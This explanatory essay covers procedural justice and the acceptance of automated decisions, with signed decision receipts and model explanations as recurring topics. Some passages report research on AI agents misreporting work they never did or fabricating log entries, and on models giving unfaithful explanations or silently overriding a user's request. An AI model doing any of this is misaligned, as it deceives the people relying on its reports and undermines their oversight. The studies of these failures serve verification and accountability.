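# Perceived Process Control and the Acceptance of Automated Decisions: What Receipts and Explanations Do

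## What process control is and how it is measured

In the psychology of justice, process control means a person's influence over what reaches a decision-maker before a decision about her, including the evidence, the arguments and her own account of what happened. Decision control means influence over the decision itself, such as the power to choose, veto or change it. John Thibaut, a psychologist, and Laurens Walker, a law professor, drew this distinction in the 1970s in research on courts. Others have since applied it to workplaces, policing and decisions that software makes or prepares.

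The distinction matters because people care a great deal about how a decision is made, and many accept an unwelcome result more readily if the procedure seems fair to them. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) found this in a review of some thirty years of research. An organisation that automates its decisions can let people put their case first or appeal afterwards. It can also give them an explanation, meaning an account of why the decision came out as it did, or a receipt, meaning a record of what the system did in their case. Some of these measures give people influence over the decision or what goes into it, while others only inform them about it. Whether being informed produces any sense of control is an open question.

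### Control over the evidence and control over the verdict

Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, uses the definitions from Thibaut and Walker's 1978 article. Decision control is the degree to which the parties to a dispute can dictate its outcome on their own. Process control is control over the "development and selection of information" on which the tribunal bases its decision. It covers who investigates, who requests which documents, and who presents what. In this scheme, the tribunal gains whatever control the parties lose.

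Procedures differ in who controls the process and who controls the decision. Under the inquisitorial procedure typical of continental Europe, the judge gathers the information, hears the parties when he sees fit, and decides. Under the adversarial procedure of English and American courts, the parties investigate and present their cases, and the judge decides. In plain bargaining, the parties control both the process and the decision.

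Suppose a freelance worker applies online for a bank loan. An operation kept her from working for five months last year, but her income has since recovered. The bank's form asks for her income over the past twelve months and has no place to mention the operation. An automated system scores the form and rejects her application. She had a little influence over the information the system used, since she typed in the figures, but the bank chose the fields, and selecting the information is half of what Thibaut and Walker meant by process control. Under their classification, she went through something close to an inquisitorial procedure.

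Thibaut and Walker might not have objected. They recommended inquisitorial procedure for disputes about truth, with science as the model. They recommended adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, and they counted all litigation as conflicts of this kind. A loan refusal doesn't fit clearly into either category, because the bank treats it as a prediction about repayment, while the applicant wants money that the bank would rather not risk. Sevier's experiments suggest that lay people make finer distinctions between cases than Thibaut and Walker did. His participants saw a murder case in which the killer's identity was in question as mainly a matter of truth, and they were more willing to regard a tribunal as legitimate when its procedure suited the kind of dispute. If people see credit scoring as a matter of fact, they may miss process control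 less than the research on courts suggests.

### From process control to voice

*Procedure*, a 1976 study by LaTour, Houlden and colleagues from Thibaut and Walker's group, treated the opportunity to present evidence and control over how the presentation goes as separate criteria. For example, a party who may speak for ten minutes at the end of a hearing that the judge has planned has the opportunity but very little control.

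Much of the later research studies this opportunity under the name "voice", meaning the chance to state one's views to the decision-maker, whether or not they change the outcome. The broader term suits settings that have no evidence in the legal sense, such as a pay review, and it lets researchers examine whether people value speaking even when it can't change the outcome. It is also looser, because a statement that the decision-maker hears and sets aside still counts as voice. Such a statement probably doesn't count as process control under Thibaut and Walker's wording, which refers to the information on which the decision is based.

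Control is also only one of several standards for judging whether a procedure is fair. Tyler's *What is procedural justice* discusses the two kinds of control alongside a separate list by the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who held that a fair procedure is consistent, unbiased, accurate, correctable, ethical and representative of the people it affects. An applicant can have no say in a procedure and still find it fair by nearly all of these criteria.

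Researchers who study algorithms have stretched the terms again. In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) count influence over the rules by which an algorithm interprets its data as process control. They define "outcome control" as the ability to appeal or modify a decision, but these are very different powers. Someone who appeals is asking somebody else to decide again. In Lee and colleagues' laboratory study, groups of participants could move goods among themselves after an algorithm had divided them, which is decision control in the full sense. They place explanation under transparency, separate from both kinds of control.

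### Four judgements of fairness

Organisational psychologists distinguish four kinds of fairness judgement, only one of which is about how a decision was made. *Adding the “In” to Justice* (Colquitt, Long and colleagues, 2015) defines each kind by the rules people expect an authority to follow.

- Distributive fairness concerns the outcome: whether people get a share in proportion to what they put in.
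- Procedural fairness concerns the way the authority reached the decision, with rules such as consistency, accuracy, freedom from bias, and voice.
- Interpersonal fairness concerns respect and propriety in the treatment of the person.
- Informational fairness concerns the account that the person receives: whether it is truthful and whether it justifies the decision.

The loan applicant might have any of these kinds of complaint. She might think that her record earned her the loan, or that a form with no space to mention an operation is a poor way to decide. She might find the message insulting. Or she might find the stated reason vague, or suspect that it is untrue. She can hold any one of these complaints without the others, and a better letter would address only those about the insulting message and the stated reason.

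Research on algorithms has not kept this scheme intact. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 empirical studies and found their concepts and measures very inconsistent. Some computer scientists use "procedural fairness" much more narrowly, to mean whether the system takes certain sensitive features as inputs. Interpersonal fairness between people is about courtesy, but in the version for algorithms that Starke and colleagues describe, it is about privacy and not using protected data. A result about the "procedural fairness" of an algorithm may therefore have nothing to do with whether anyone had a chance to speak.

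### What the questionnaire items measure

Most of the evidence on perceived control comes from questionnaires, which often take their items from a scale that the organisational psychologist Jason Colquitt published in 2001. Respondents rate how far each item was true in their case, from 1 (to a very small extent) to 5 (to a very large extent).

The procedural scale has seven items, paraphrased here. The first is whether you could express your views and feelings during the procedure, and the second is whether you had influence over the outcome. Both derive from Thibaut and Walker. The other five are whether the procedure was consistent, free of bias, based on accurate information, open to appeal and ethical.

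On the informational scale, respondents rate the person who communicated with them on whether that person was candid, explained the procedure thoroughly, gave a reasonable explanation, provided details in good time, and tailored those details to the respondent's needs. "They explained it to me" and "I had a say" are thus items on separate scales, and a respondent can consistently answer 5 to the first and 1 to the second.

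Researchers usually report one procedural score, the mean of the seven items, which can rise even when perceived control does not. Suppose a bank starts issuing receipts, and this leads applicants to rate the procedure one point higher on consistency, freedom from bias and accuracy, and the same on the other four items. The procedural score rises by three sevenths of a point, about 0.43. A reader who takes "procedural fairness" to mean control would conclude that receipts provide it, even though no applicant feels more in control.

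Two studies give some reason to examine the items separately. Maharee-Lawler, Rodwell and Noblet (2014), in *A step toward a common measure of organizational justice*, analysed public-sector responses to Colquitt's scale. They found the expected four dimensions and signs of a further factor, which they named procedural-voice justice, but they studied a single setting and called for more representative samples. Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, gave adapted versions of the seven procedural items to 267 people who had read about a refused loan. When they analysed the items separately, they found that people could rate voice and influence over the outcome negatively even when the bank offered an appeal.

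The wording of the items also has limits. The first item measures the chance to speak, which is voice. No item directly measures whether anyone took those views into account, though the item on influence comes closest. Colquitt and colleagues also criticize the 2001 scale because its items cover only how far an authority followed the rules of fairness, not whether it broke them. An applicant the bank did not consult and one it refused to hear may both circle 1 on the voice item. In their field study, a measure that also included violations explained more of people's reactions than the usual kind did.

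### Feeling in control, having control, and going along

All these items measure perceived control, which is a person's belief about her influence. Actual control is a fact about the procedure, and we can test for it by imagining that the person had acted differently. The applicant had some process control if sending in a doctor's letter would have given the system or the loan officer different information to base the decision on. She had decision control if her own choice could have determined or blocked the result.

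People can believe they have process control when they do not, or have it without realizing it. If the bank adds a text box headed "Anything else we should know?" but stores the answers in a file that neither the system nor the staff ever opens, an applicant may feel that she has presented her case even though she has no process control. Another applicant may not know that she could have corrected an old error in her credit file before applying, so she feels she had no control when she had some. Yurrita and colleagues similarly note that a process that is fair by some objective standard may still not seem fair to the people it affects. Researchers cannot tell from a questionnaire alone which of these situations a respondent is in, so someone also has to examine the procedure.

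Acceptance is willingness to abide by a decision, which is separate from thinking it fair. Researchers measure it by what people say or by what they do, such as complaining, appealing, complying or taking their business elsewhere. A person may let a refusal she thinks very unfair go because complaining would take a day, while another may think the procedure decent and appeal because it allows her to. Appeal counts are therefore hard to interpret when an experiment varies the right to appeal, since the same change can raise both fairness ratings and the number of appeals. Many experiments avoid this problem by measuring only ratings. Participants in Yurrita and colleagues' study judged the refusal of a fictional applicant called Kim, so they had no decision of their own to accept or resist.

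### One refusal, five ways

The freelancer's application can run in five versions. The operation, the form and the first refusal stay the same unless the version changes them.

| Version | What she gets | Process control | Decision control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | A message that the bank declines | Only her answers to the bank's own questions | None |
| Refusal with a reason | The message, and the ground: income over twelve months too low for the sum | The same as with a bare refusal | None |
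| Refusal with a receipt | The message, and a record of what the system did, when and under which rule | The same as with a bare refusal | None |
| A chance to state her circumstances beforehand | Room to describe the operation and attach proof before the bank decides | Real, provided that the statement reaches whatever or whoever decides | None |
| An appeal afterwards | A right to have the bank review the refusal | Real over the second decision if she may add information; otherwise no more than before | None over the result, though she can make the bank decide again |

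The reason and the receipt both arrive after the decision, so neither can change what went into it, but they may still be useful later. If the reason shows her that the twelve-month figure led to the rejection, she can wait until the bad months drop out of it and apply again. If the receipt shows that the system applied the wrong rule, she has grounds to challenge the decision, provided that somebody is obliged to hear the challenge. Yurrita and colleagues observe that people can contest a decision meaningfully only when they have solid arguments, and that they need explanations to build them. A reason or a receipt can therefore make another form of control more useful, but it gives only information to an applicant who has no appeal and does not intend to reapply.

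The study of Kim's loan included two kinds of appeal. In one, Kim could object and send in new information, and the same system then evaluated the application again. In the other, a human reviewer made a completely new decision from the information already on file. The freelancer would do better with the first, because the form left out a fact that matters to her case. With the second, the new reviewer would still be working from the same twelve-month figure, though many people might feel that this was the more generous offer.

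None of the five versions gives her decision control. She would have some if the bank let her choose between a smaller loan now and a full review in a month, or if it needed her consent to refuse the loan.

There are four competing explanations for why a sense of control, or something like it, makes people readier to accept a decision. On the instrumental view, people value having a say because it can change the outcome in their favour. On the relational view, they value it because an authority that listens shows them that they count as members of the group. On the informational view, people who cannot tell whether to trust an authority judge its decisions by how it treats them. The sceptical or "double-edged sword" view, named after MacCoun's description of procedural fairness, is that an authority can produce the sense of control, and the acceptance that comes with it, without giving people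 any control.

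## What an AI receipt records and how it differs from an explanation

A receipt for an automated decision is a small structured file that a computer writes when the decision is made. The bank could send the freelancer one with its refusal. Many current designs come from people who build AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for someone by calling other software, such as a mail service or a database. These developers want a record of what an agent did, and under which rules, that can still serve as evidence if someone later has a motive to rewrite the log. Their proposals describe in detail what a receipt could contain, although they were not designed for refused applicants.

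### The fields of a signed receipt

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) describes a receipt format for cases where an agent asks to use a tool and a gateway checks the request against a policy. In one example, an agent asks to delete a database and the gateway refuses. Anyone can define further types of receipt, so a bank could adapt the format to loans. The receipt below uses Farley's fields, with invented values for the freelancer's case.

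```
{
  "payload": {
    "type": "examplebank:loan-decision",
    "tool_name": "approve_loan",
    "decision": "deny",
    "reason": "income_12m_below_minimum",
    "policy_digest": "sha256:5b1e...07ac",
    "payload_digest": { "hash": "9c40...e2d1", "size": 2184 },
    "issued_at": "2026-11-12T09:41:07Z",
    "issuer_id": "sb:issuer:7QmR2kLxV9pd"
  },
  "signature": {
    "alg": "EdDSA",
    "kid": "sb:issuer:7QmR2kLxV9pd",
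    "sig": "3fa9...c610"
  }
}
```

The issuer is whoever signed the receipt, here the bank's lending system. The tool name shows what the request was for, here a loan approval. The decision is one of four values: allow, deny, limit the rate of requests, or hold until a human approves. The reason is a short code. The two digests are hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from longer files, one from the bank's lending rules and one from her application.

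Farley requires a receipt of this kind to include the type, issuer, time, tool name, decision and signature. The reason and the policy digest are optional, so a bank could issue a valid receipt stating only that it refused a loan at 9:41. That would add little to a bare refusal.

To protect privacy, Farley also bars issuers from putting raw prompts or the details of a request into the receipt. The freelancer's receipt would contain a fingerprint of the file that held her income, but not the income itself. It would have no field for anything she might have wanted to say. Although every entry was accurate, the receipt would omit her operation, which the bank's form did not cover.

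### What hashing and signing prove

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. Changing a single character of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. If the bank publishes its lending rules, the freelancer, or more likely a consumer group acting for her, can calculate their digest by Farley's method and compare it with the one on her receipt. A match shows that the receipt refers to exactly those rules. If the bank keeps the rules or the method secret, the digest is what Farley calls an "opaque label".

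A match doesn't show that the system applied the rules correctly. If the rules are fixed, someone could check by running them again on her application, but the receipt contains neither the rules nor the application.

Signing uses a pair of keys, one that the bank keeps secret and one that it publishes. The bank's software first arranges the contents of the receipt in a standard order, so that the same contents always produce the same characters. It then calculates the signature from those characters and the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature without contacting the bank. If someone changes the reason code to "documents missing", the check fails.

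The bank can still sign a new receipt with a different reason, since it holds the secret key. But the freelancer has the original, and the bank would find it hard to deny having issued it. She also has to get the public key from somewhere other than the receipt, because a forger could supply a false receipt with a matching key. Farley considers a signature checked against a key supplied with the receipt worse than none, because it gives false assurance.

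A valid signature does not prove that the decision was right or that the stated reason was the real one. If the bank's system rejected the freelancer because of her postcode and then recorded the code for low income, the signature would still verify.

Farley makes the same point about an optional evidence field, where an issuer can state that it confirmed the applicant's identity. The issuer's signature proves only that the issuer claimed this. For independent support, the reader needs a second signature from a party outside the issuer's control. For instance, a tax office could sign a statement of the freelancer's income, which would support the figure but would not mean that the office agreed with the refusal.

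Receipts can also be missing. Farley lets issuers chain them by including each receipt's hash in the next. Removing a receipt from the middle breaks the chain, but removing the latest one leaves no sign, and Farley observes that the latest is usually the one an operator would prefer to hide. An issuer can also keep two versions of the chain and show each to different people.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on this weakness. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log caught none of them, while a log kept outside the software caught all 28. The chain protected the entries the software supplied, even the false ones. If the bank ran the freelancer's application twice, got an approval and a refusal, and issued a receipt only for the refusal, that receipt would pass every check.

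### Whom a receipt is for

Three kinds of people might want a receipt: an auditor who checks the organisation, a delegator who sent an agent to do something, and the decision subject.

Farley's format best suits auditors, including regulators, who can collect thousands of receipts, compare them with the published policy and look for gaps. *Compliance Profile of Signed Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Gomes Marques, 2026) develops this use by linking the fields of such receipts to legal duties, including those in Articles 12 and 26 of the EU AI Act. Article 12 covers record-keeping, and Article 26 covers the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems.

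People who delegate work to an agent have a different problem, because the agent may report work it never did. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the runtime, the software that carries out the language model's tool calls, writes a signed receipt for each call. The receipt records the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, some extracted facts and the time. The model cannot forge a receipt because it has no access to the signing key.

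The runtime checks the model's output against the receipt and flags a claim that Alice sent five emails if the receipt records three. It also marks whether a claim came directly from a tool or was inferred by the model, such as a claim that Alice seems worried. Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios, two thirds of them with planted errors. It caught 94.2 per cent of references to tool calls that never happened and 87.6 per cent of wrong counts.

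Basu's receipts protect the user against the model but not against the company that runs it, because that company also controls the runtime. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) moves the signing to the service that the agent calls. The agent carries a token containing its owner's public encryption key. The service checks the token, signs a receipt of the request it received, encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and posts it to a public log that nobody can alter without detection. The owner later finds and decrypts her receipts without relying on the agent or its operator. Figuera concedes that there is no receipt if the agent never contacts the service, that a service may collude with the operator, and that services currently have little reason to issue receipts.

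Suppose the freelancer had sent an agent to apply for the loan. With Basu's receipts, she could check its claim that it submitted the form. With Figuera's, the bank would confirm what it received, and if she had kept a copy of the application, she could check whether the agent had changed it. She still wouldn't learn why the bank refused. Figuera's design also relies on the bank as an independent witness to what the agent did, but the bank is the other party in a dispute about the refusal.

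*The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) proposes a "decision receipt" for product analysts at companies whose customers send agents. In Gupta's example, two customers' agents book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is near a meeting. The booking records look alike, so the hotel cannot tell whether to invest in soundproofing or transport. The receipt separates what the agent did, what the customer told it, what the agent inferred, and what the customer later confirmed.

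Gupta tested one small part of this on artificial data, without human participants. In nine comparisons, records of the agents' actions were never enough to determine which investment customers would prefer. Adding a language model's report of each customer's stated priority was enough in three comparisons, while using a simple program to copy the priority directly from the customer's entry was enough in seven.

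None of these designs is meant mainly for the decision subject, although Figuera's survey of related projects lists one with a type named "ContestabilityReceipt". Gupta's separation could be useful to a decision subject. A loan receipt might have one line for what the applicant stated and another for whether the system used it. The freelancer would then have evidence that the bank knew nothing about her operation. As *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out, people cannot contest a rule or an input that nobody recorded, though even a good record does not give them the right to contest it.

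These formats are also still proposals. Farley submitted his to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, but anyone may submit a draft there, and drafts lapse after six months unless the author renews them. The IETF lists Farley's June 2026 revision as an individual draft that no standards group has taken on, and an August revision has the same status. At least two competing drafts, Emirdag's *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (2026) and Toraman's *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), are also individual submissions. Both build on SCITT, an IETF project on verifiable records for supply chains.

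### When a model explains its own decision

The bank could send the freelancer a paragraph written by a language model instead of a file of codes. She would find it much easier to read. But if the same model made the decision, the paragraph is a separate output and may not describe what produced that decision.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the system reached its output. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) regard the choice between plausibility and faithfulness as partly a moral question, because it depends on what we want people to be able to do with the explanation.

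One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change the facts and run the model again. If the explanation gives income as the deciding factor, changing the income should change the answer, and changing something else should not. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes a version of this test in which the model generates a change that is supposed to reverse its answer. Researchers then submit the changed case in a new conversation that doesn't include the earlier answer. According to the paper's subtitle, these explanations are unreliable.

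*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) includes an example similar to a credit decision. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a woman earned more than $50,000 a year and gave her occupation as the main factor. The researchers then changed her race from White to Black and her marital status from never married to divorced, but kept her occupation the same. The model reversed its prediction, although its original explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status.

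Overall, the paper argues that models' explanations help people predict what the models will do. The example is compatible with this, because explanations can be informative on average and still leave out race in a particular case. A good average may satisfy an auditor, but it doesn't help an applicant whose own explanation leaves out race.

In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models choose among candidates, such as films, from short profiles and then state what a rejected profile lacked. In about 32 per cent of the specific complaints, the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. Where the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again.

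With three models and four candidates, supplying the fact moved the choice towards the edited profile more than adding an irrelevant sentence did (odds ratio 3.57). Rastogi did not find this with three other models, though that test may have been too small. The strongest result was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect in the profile that the model's output had criticized than in one it had not mentioned. If a lending model behaved like this, an applicant who sent in a missing document might get a new decision for reasons unrelated to the document's contents.

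Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit factors that affected the answer. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was a fascist dictator. The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and its reasoning didn't show that it was overriding the request.

It is hard to say how common such failures are in the newest models, because Rastogi used models with at most 14 billion parameters and Sonnet 4.5 has since had stronger successors. But capable models still have trouble with a related task, in which a rule system makes the decision and the language model only explains it. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar V (2026) scored 141,750 such explanations from 20 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5.

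An explanation can be true but incomplete when several rules each justify a refusal. In one case, the rules for American public housing barred a family both because its assets were above $100,000 and because it owned a suitable home. The model's explanation mentioned only the assets. A family that reduced its assets and reapplied would be refused again.

Arunkumar V defines a reason as a set of facts that is enough for a refusal, but would not be if any fact were removed. Facts that define the request itself are left out of these sets. An explanation can lead to approval only if it cites at least one fact from every reason that the person may change. The family's reasons were {assets} and {home}, and the explanation failed because it cited only {assets}.

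In Arunkumar V's test, an explanation of a refusal passes if some change to the facts it cites would reverse the decision. In six of the seven rule systems examined, no single correct reason was enough to pass in at least 95 per cent of the refusals with two or more reasons. The strongest models passed in 92 to 99 per cent of such cases, usually by covering more of the reasons. When there were four or more independent reasons, most of the runs with reasoning switched on, or with the strongest models, fell below 80 per cent. These pass rates are generous, because an explanation can pass without telling the reader which change to make.

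The sample receipt has the same weakness because it gives only one code. If the bank also requires three years of self-employment and the freelancer has two, she could wait for her bad months to drop out of the calculation and still be refused. A receipt listing every rule that applied would help her more than a well-written paragraph about one of them.

A bank could put a model's explanation into a signed receipt. This would make it harder for the bank to change that explanation when an applicant appeals, but the signature would not make the explanation any more faithful to how the model reached its decision.

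The information the freelancer needs may also depend on what she wants to do. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) separates advice on how to qualify next time, such as waiting for the bad months to drop out, from evidence that the decision was wrong. To contest the refusal, she would have to show that she could repay the loan now, and her operation and recent income might help her show this.

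### Notices and reviews that the law requires

Several laws already oblige organisations to tell people about automated decisions, but few of them also give people a chance to speak.

| Duty | Information | Chance to speak | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Yes, on request | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Not by itself | Yes | Yes, with a human involved |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, on request | No | No |
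| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Yes | Not by itself | Through a separate complaint under Article 20 |
| US adverse-action notices | Yes, or on request | Only to dispute errors in a credit report | Of the report, not of the refusal |

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. The Court of Justice of the EU interpreted this right in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract of ten euros a month after an automated credit check.

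Metikoš and van Domselaar report that the Court found "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works. The main purpose of this right is to let people contest the decision. The Court did not accept a bare mathematical formula as an explanation. It suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The freelancer's bank could comply by telling her what income would have been enough, provided that this was true of the system and no other rule prevented it.

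Article 22(3) goes further by requiring a company that may make fully automated decisions, because a contract requires them or the person has consented, to let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The freelancer could use this to describe her operation, which would give her voice and perhaps process control, but not decision control. Metikoš and van Domselaar stress that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only fully automated decisions. Article 22(3) has the same limit, so a bank may fall outside both if its loan officers make the decisions themselves and treat a score as one consideration.

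Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of these cases because it also applies when a high-risk system only assists a human. It entitles people to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that the Act gives people hardly any other procedural rights, apart from a right to lodge a complaint.

It is less clear when people can start to rely on Article 86. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments known as the Omnibus entered into force that July and moved the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028 ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). Credit scoring is in the group with the earlier date. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only decisions based on high-risk systems, so a lender could argue that it has no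 practical effect before December 2027.

The Digital Services Act deals with online content, so it would not apply to a loan decision. When a social network removes a post or suspends an account, Article 17 requires it to give the user a statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on, any use of automation, and the ways to object. Under Article 20, all but the smallest platforms must also accept complaints for at least six months after the decision, and they may not rely on automation alone to resolve them. The statement of reasons gives the user something specific to dispute in a complaint.

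In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B require a lender that refuses credit to give specific reasons or tell the applicant she can ask for them. Saying that she missed the required score is not enough. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, so a plausible but unfaithful paragraph from a language model would not comply. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also lets the applicant see the report and dispute errors with the agency that compiled it. But the freelancer's twelve-month income figure is correct, so she has no error to dispute, and neither act requires the bank to hear about her operation.

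## The view that control matters because it can change the outcome

Thibaut and Walker argued in a 1975 book of experiments, and again in their 1978 article "A Theory of Procedure", that people want a say because it can change the outcome. If this instrumental view is right, a receipt or an explanation should matter to people only to the extent that it helps them get a better result.

### Why people give up the verdict and keep the evidence

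The argument starts from conflicts of interest. As Sevier explains it, the parties to such a conflict will never agree that one solution is correct, so they judge a decision by who gets what. Each would like to decide the matter alone, but the other won't allow it, so they need a third party.

Thibaut and Walker's first experiments fit this step. Diamond and Zeisel, who reviewed Thibaut and Walker's book in 1977, report that participants wanted a third party to have more control when they were competing, when time was short, and when a standard for settling the matter already existed. The reviewers were not convinced that this explains why people go to court, because the experiment did not allow compromise and most real lawsuits end in compromise.

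A party who has given up control over the verdict can still protect her interests by presenting evidence. She usually knows more about her own case than the judge does, and Thibaut and Walker wrote that she can present it "with full particularities and contexts". They expected her evidence to be biased because she wants to win, but they also thought people would be more likely to find a result fair if they could shape it this way. Process control thus substitutes for the decision control she gave up. The freelancer is in this position because her bank makes the decision but only she knows about the operation.

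Control over the evidence changes what reaches the judge. In one of the book's experiments, participants played lawyers who used points to buy facts about a case. Some were rewarded for winning for a client, others for helping the judge decide accurately. When only a quarter of the facts favoured the client, the lawyers working for the client bought more facts than those working for the court. According to Sevier, they also passed on almost none of the unfavourable facts, while the lawyers working for the court passed on favourable and unfavourable facts in nearly equal proportion. Diamond and Zeisel objected that a real lawyer with many cases might neglect a weak one. That objection applies less to a loan applicant, who has only her own case to argue.

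Another experiment more closely resembles credit scoring. Participants heard a series of earlier cases, most of which involved unlawful conduct, and then fifty facts about a new case, half of them for each side. The earlier cases swayed participants more when one person presented all fifty facts than when a prosecutor and a defender presented half each. A scoring system is designed to rate applicants based on earlier cases, so an applicant who differs from past borrowers has good reason to want her own evidence heard. But the deciders in this experiment were people, and a scoring system would need some way to use her evidence.

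### The espionage trial

Walker, LaTour, Lind and Thibaut (1974) studied how adversarial and inquisitorial trials feel to the person on trial. Participants were accused of illegal espionage in a simulated business dispute. The experimenters led some to believe they were guilty and others to believe they were innocent, and left the rest uninformed. Each defendant then went through one of the two kinds of trial and was found guilty or not guilty. In the adversarial trial, two lawyers, one of them the defendant's own, presented the evidence, while in the inquisitorial trial a single investigator who answered to the court presented it.

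Diamond and Zeisel report that both defendants and observers preferred the adversarial trial. More surprisingly, people judged procedures fairer if they could argue their case, even when the outcome was poor for them, according to Lind, Tyler and Huo's (1997) later account of this research.

An instrumental explanation for this result is that a convicted defendant whose own lawyer argued for him can think that he had a proper chance, and that he would have had a worse one if an investigator had chosen the evidence. But the same result would appear if people simply liked being heard, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. Lind, Kanfer and Earley later addressed this problem with an experiment in which some people could speak only after the decision.

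Thibaut and Walker also asked which features of the adversarial trial people liked. They started with the single investigator and added a second lawyer, then put that lawyer on the defendant's side, then let the defendant choose the lawyer. Each change raised the defendants' satisfaction by about the same amount, but observers responded only to the addition of the second lawyer.

This is some of the better evidence for the instrumental view, since a lawyer's loyalty matters a good deal to someone who could be convicted but very little to an observer. It is also a reason to read newer studies with caution. The people who rated Kim's refused loan in the experiment by Yurrita and colleagues were observers, and they may not have cared about kinds of control that a real applicant would want badly.

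A further experiment went against the theory. Thibaut and Walker expected defendants to feel less in control under a judge who intervened a lot than under a passive one. But people thought the trial equally just under either judge. Perhaps defendants who still have a lawyer don't feel they lose control to an active judge, or perhaps control matters less to fairness than Thibaut and Walker supposed.

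Diamond and Zeisel's main complaint was that the inquisitorial trials in the experiments were a parody. In real European courts, the lawyers suggest most of the evidence and may question witnesses once the judge has finished. In some of the experiments, the judge learned only what he asked about and decided for himself when he had heard enough. This is a fair criticism of any conclusion about France or Germany, but the simplified procedure is quite similar to the freelancer's application. The experiments may therefore be better evidence about online forms than about the courts they were meant to represent.

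The preference for adversarial trials also appeared outside the United States. *Reactions to Procedural Models for Adjudicative Conflict Resolution* reports that 178 people in the United States, Britain, France and West Germany rated four procedures and generally favoured those that left control with the parties. Later results are more mixed. Sevier cites a study in which Dutch participants preferred the inquisitorial procedure and thought it fairer, and another in which people found the two procedures equally fair if they believed the court ran the inquisitorial one reasonably.

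### Separating the two kinds of control

An adversarial trial differs from an inquisitorial one in several ways at once, so Houlden, LaTour, Walker and Thibaut (1978) examined process control and decision control separately. LaTour and colleagues, who had the results before publication, report that each kind of control separately affected which procedures people preferred. Participants who played judges or arbitrators cared more than disputants about controlling the decision and less about controlling the evidence.

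Thibaut and Walker's theory predicts that difference between the roles. The separate effects are slightly hard to reconcile with its strictest version. If process control were only a substitute for decision control, people who could veto the result would have little use for process control. If the two effects simply add up, people must have another reason to want to present their case, or must doubt that a veto is enough.

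LaTour and colleagues' 1976 study compared twelve procedures, from a judge who runs everything to plain bargaining. Students in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and in Hamburg considered an assault claim in which ten pieces of evidence favoured one side and four the other, with five dollars for the winner. The Americans mostly wanted a third party to decide, while the Germans liked mediation best, where a third party only helps the disputants reach an agreement. But both groups preferred procedures with more opportunity to present evidence, and of the procedures in which a third party decides, both chose the adversarial one.

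When the researchers asked directly about "control over the process of evidence presentation", the answers unexpectedly grouped with those about control over the decision instead of forming a separate dimension. The researchers attributed this to their wording. People may also see control over the evidence as a way to control the result, as the instrumental view implies.

If people value control for what it gets them, those with a weak case should want more of it. An earlier experiment by the same group found some sign of this. Participants with the better evidence were more willing than those with the worse to let a third party control both the evidence and the decision. Still, participants on both sides ranked the adversarial procedure first, and the 1976 study found no overall difference in preference between the roles. Self-interest seems to have shifted people's preferences a little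 without determining them.

Much of this evidence concerns which procedure people would choose before a dispute is settled. People may choose a procedure for one reason and judge it afterwards for another, although Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) point out that both the instrumental and the relational accounts assume the same motive explains both. A person choosing a procedure has good reason to ask which one she is likely to win under, but once she has lost she may care about other things. The freelancer never chose her bank's procedure and can only judge it afterwards, so the espionage trial is a better guide to her reaction than the studies of choice are.

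### Speaking when it may not matter

Later researchers studied whether people value speaking when it has no influence. Avery's thesis, *Action or opportunity*, reports an experiment with 100 undergraduates that varied both the opportunity to speak and how much speaking could affect the result. Students who thought speaking would make a difference spoke more, but students' fairness ratings depended on whether they had the opportunity, not on whether they used it. This is compatible with an instrumental motive, since an option can be worth having even if it isn't used.

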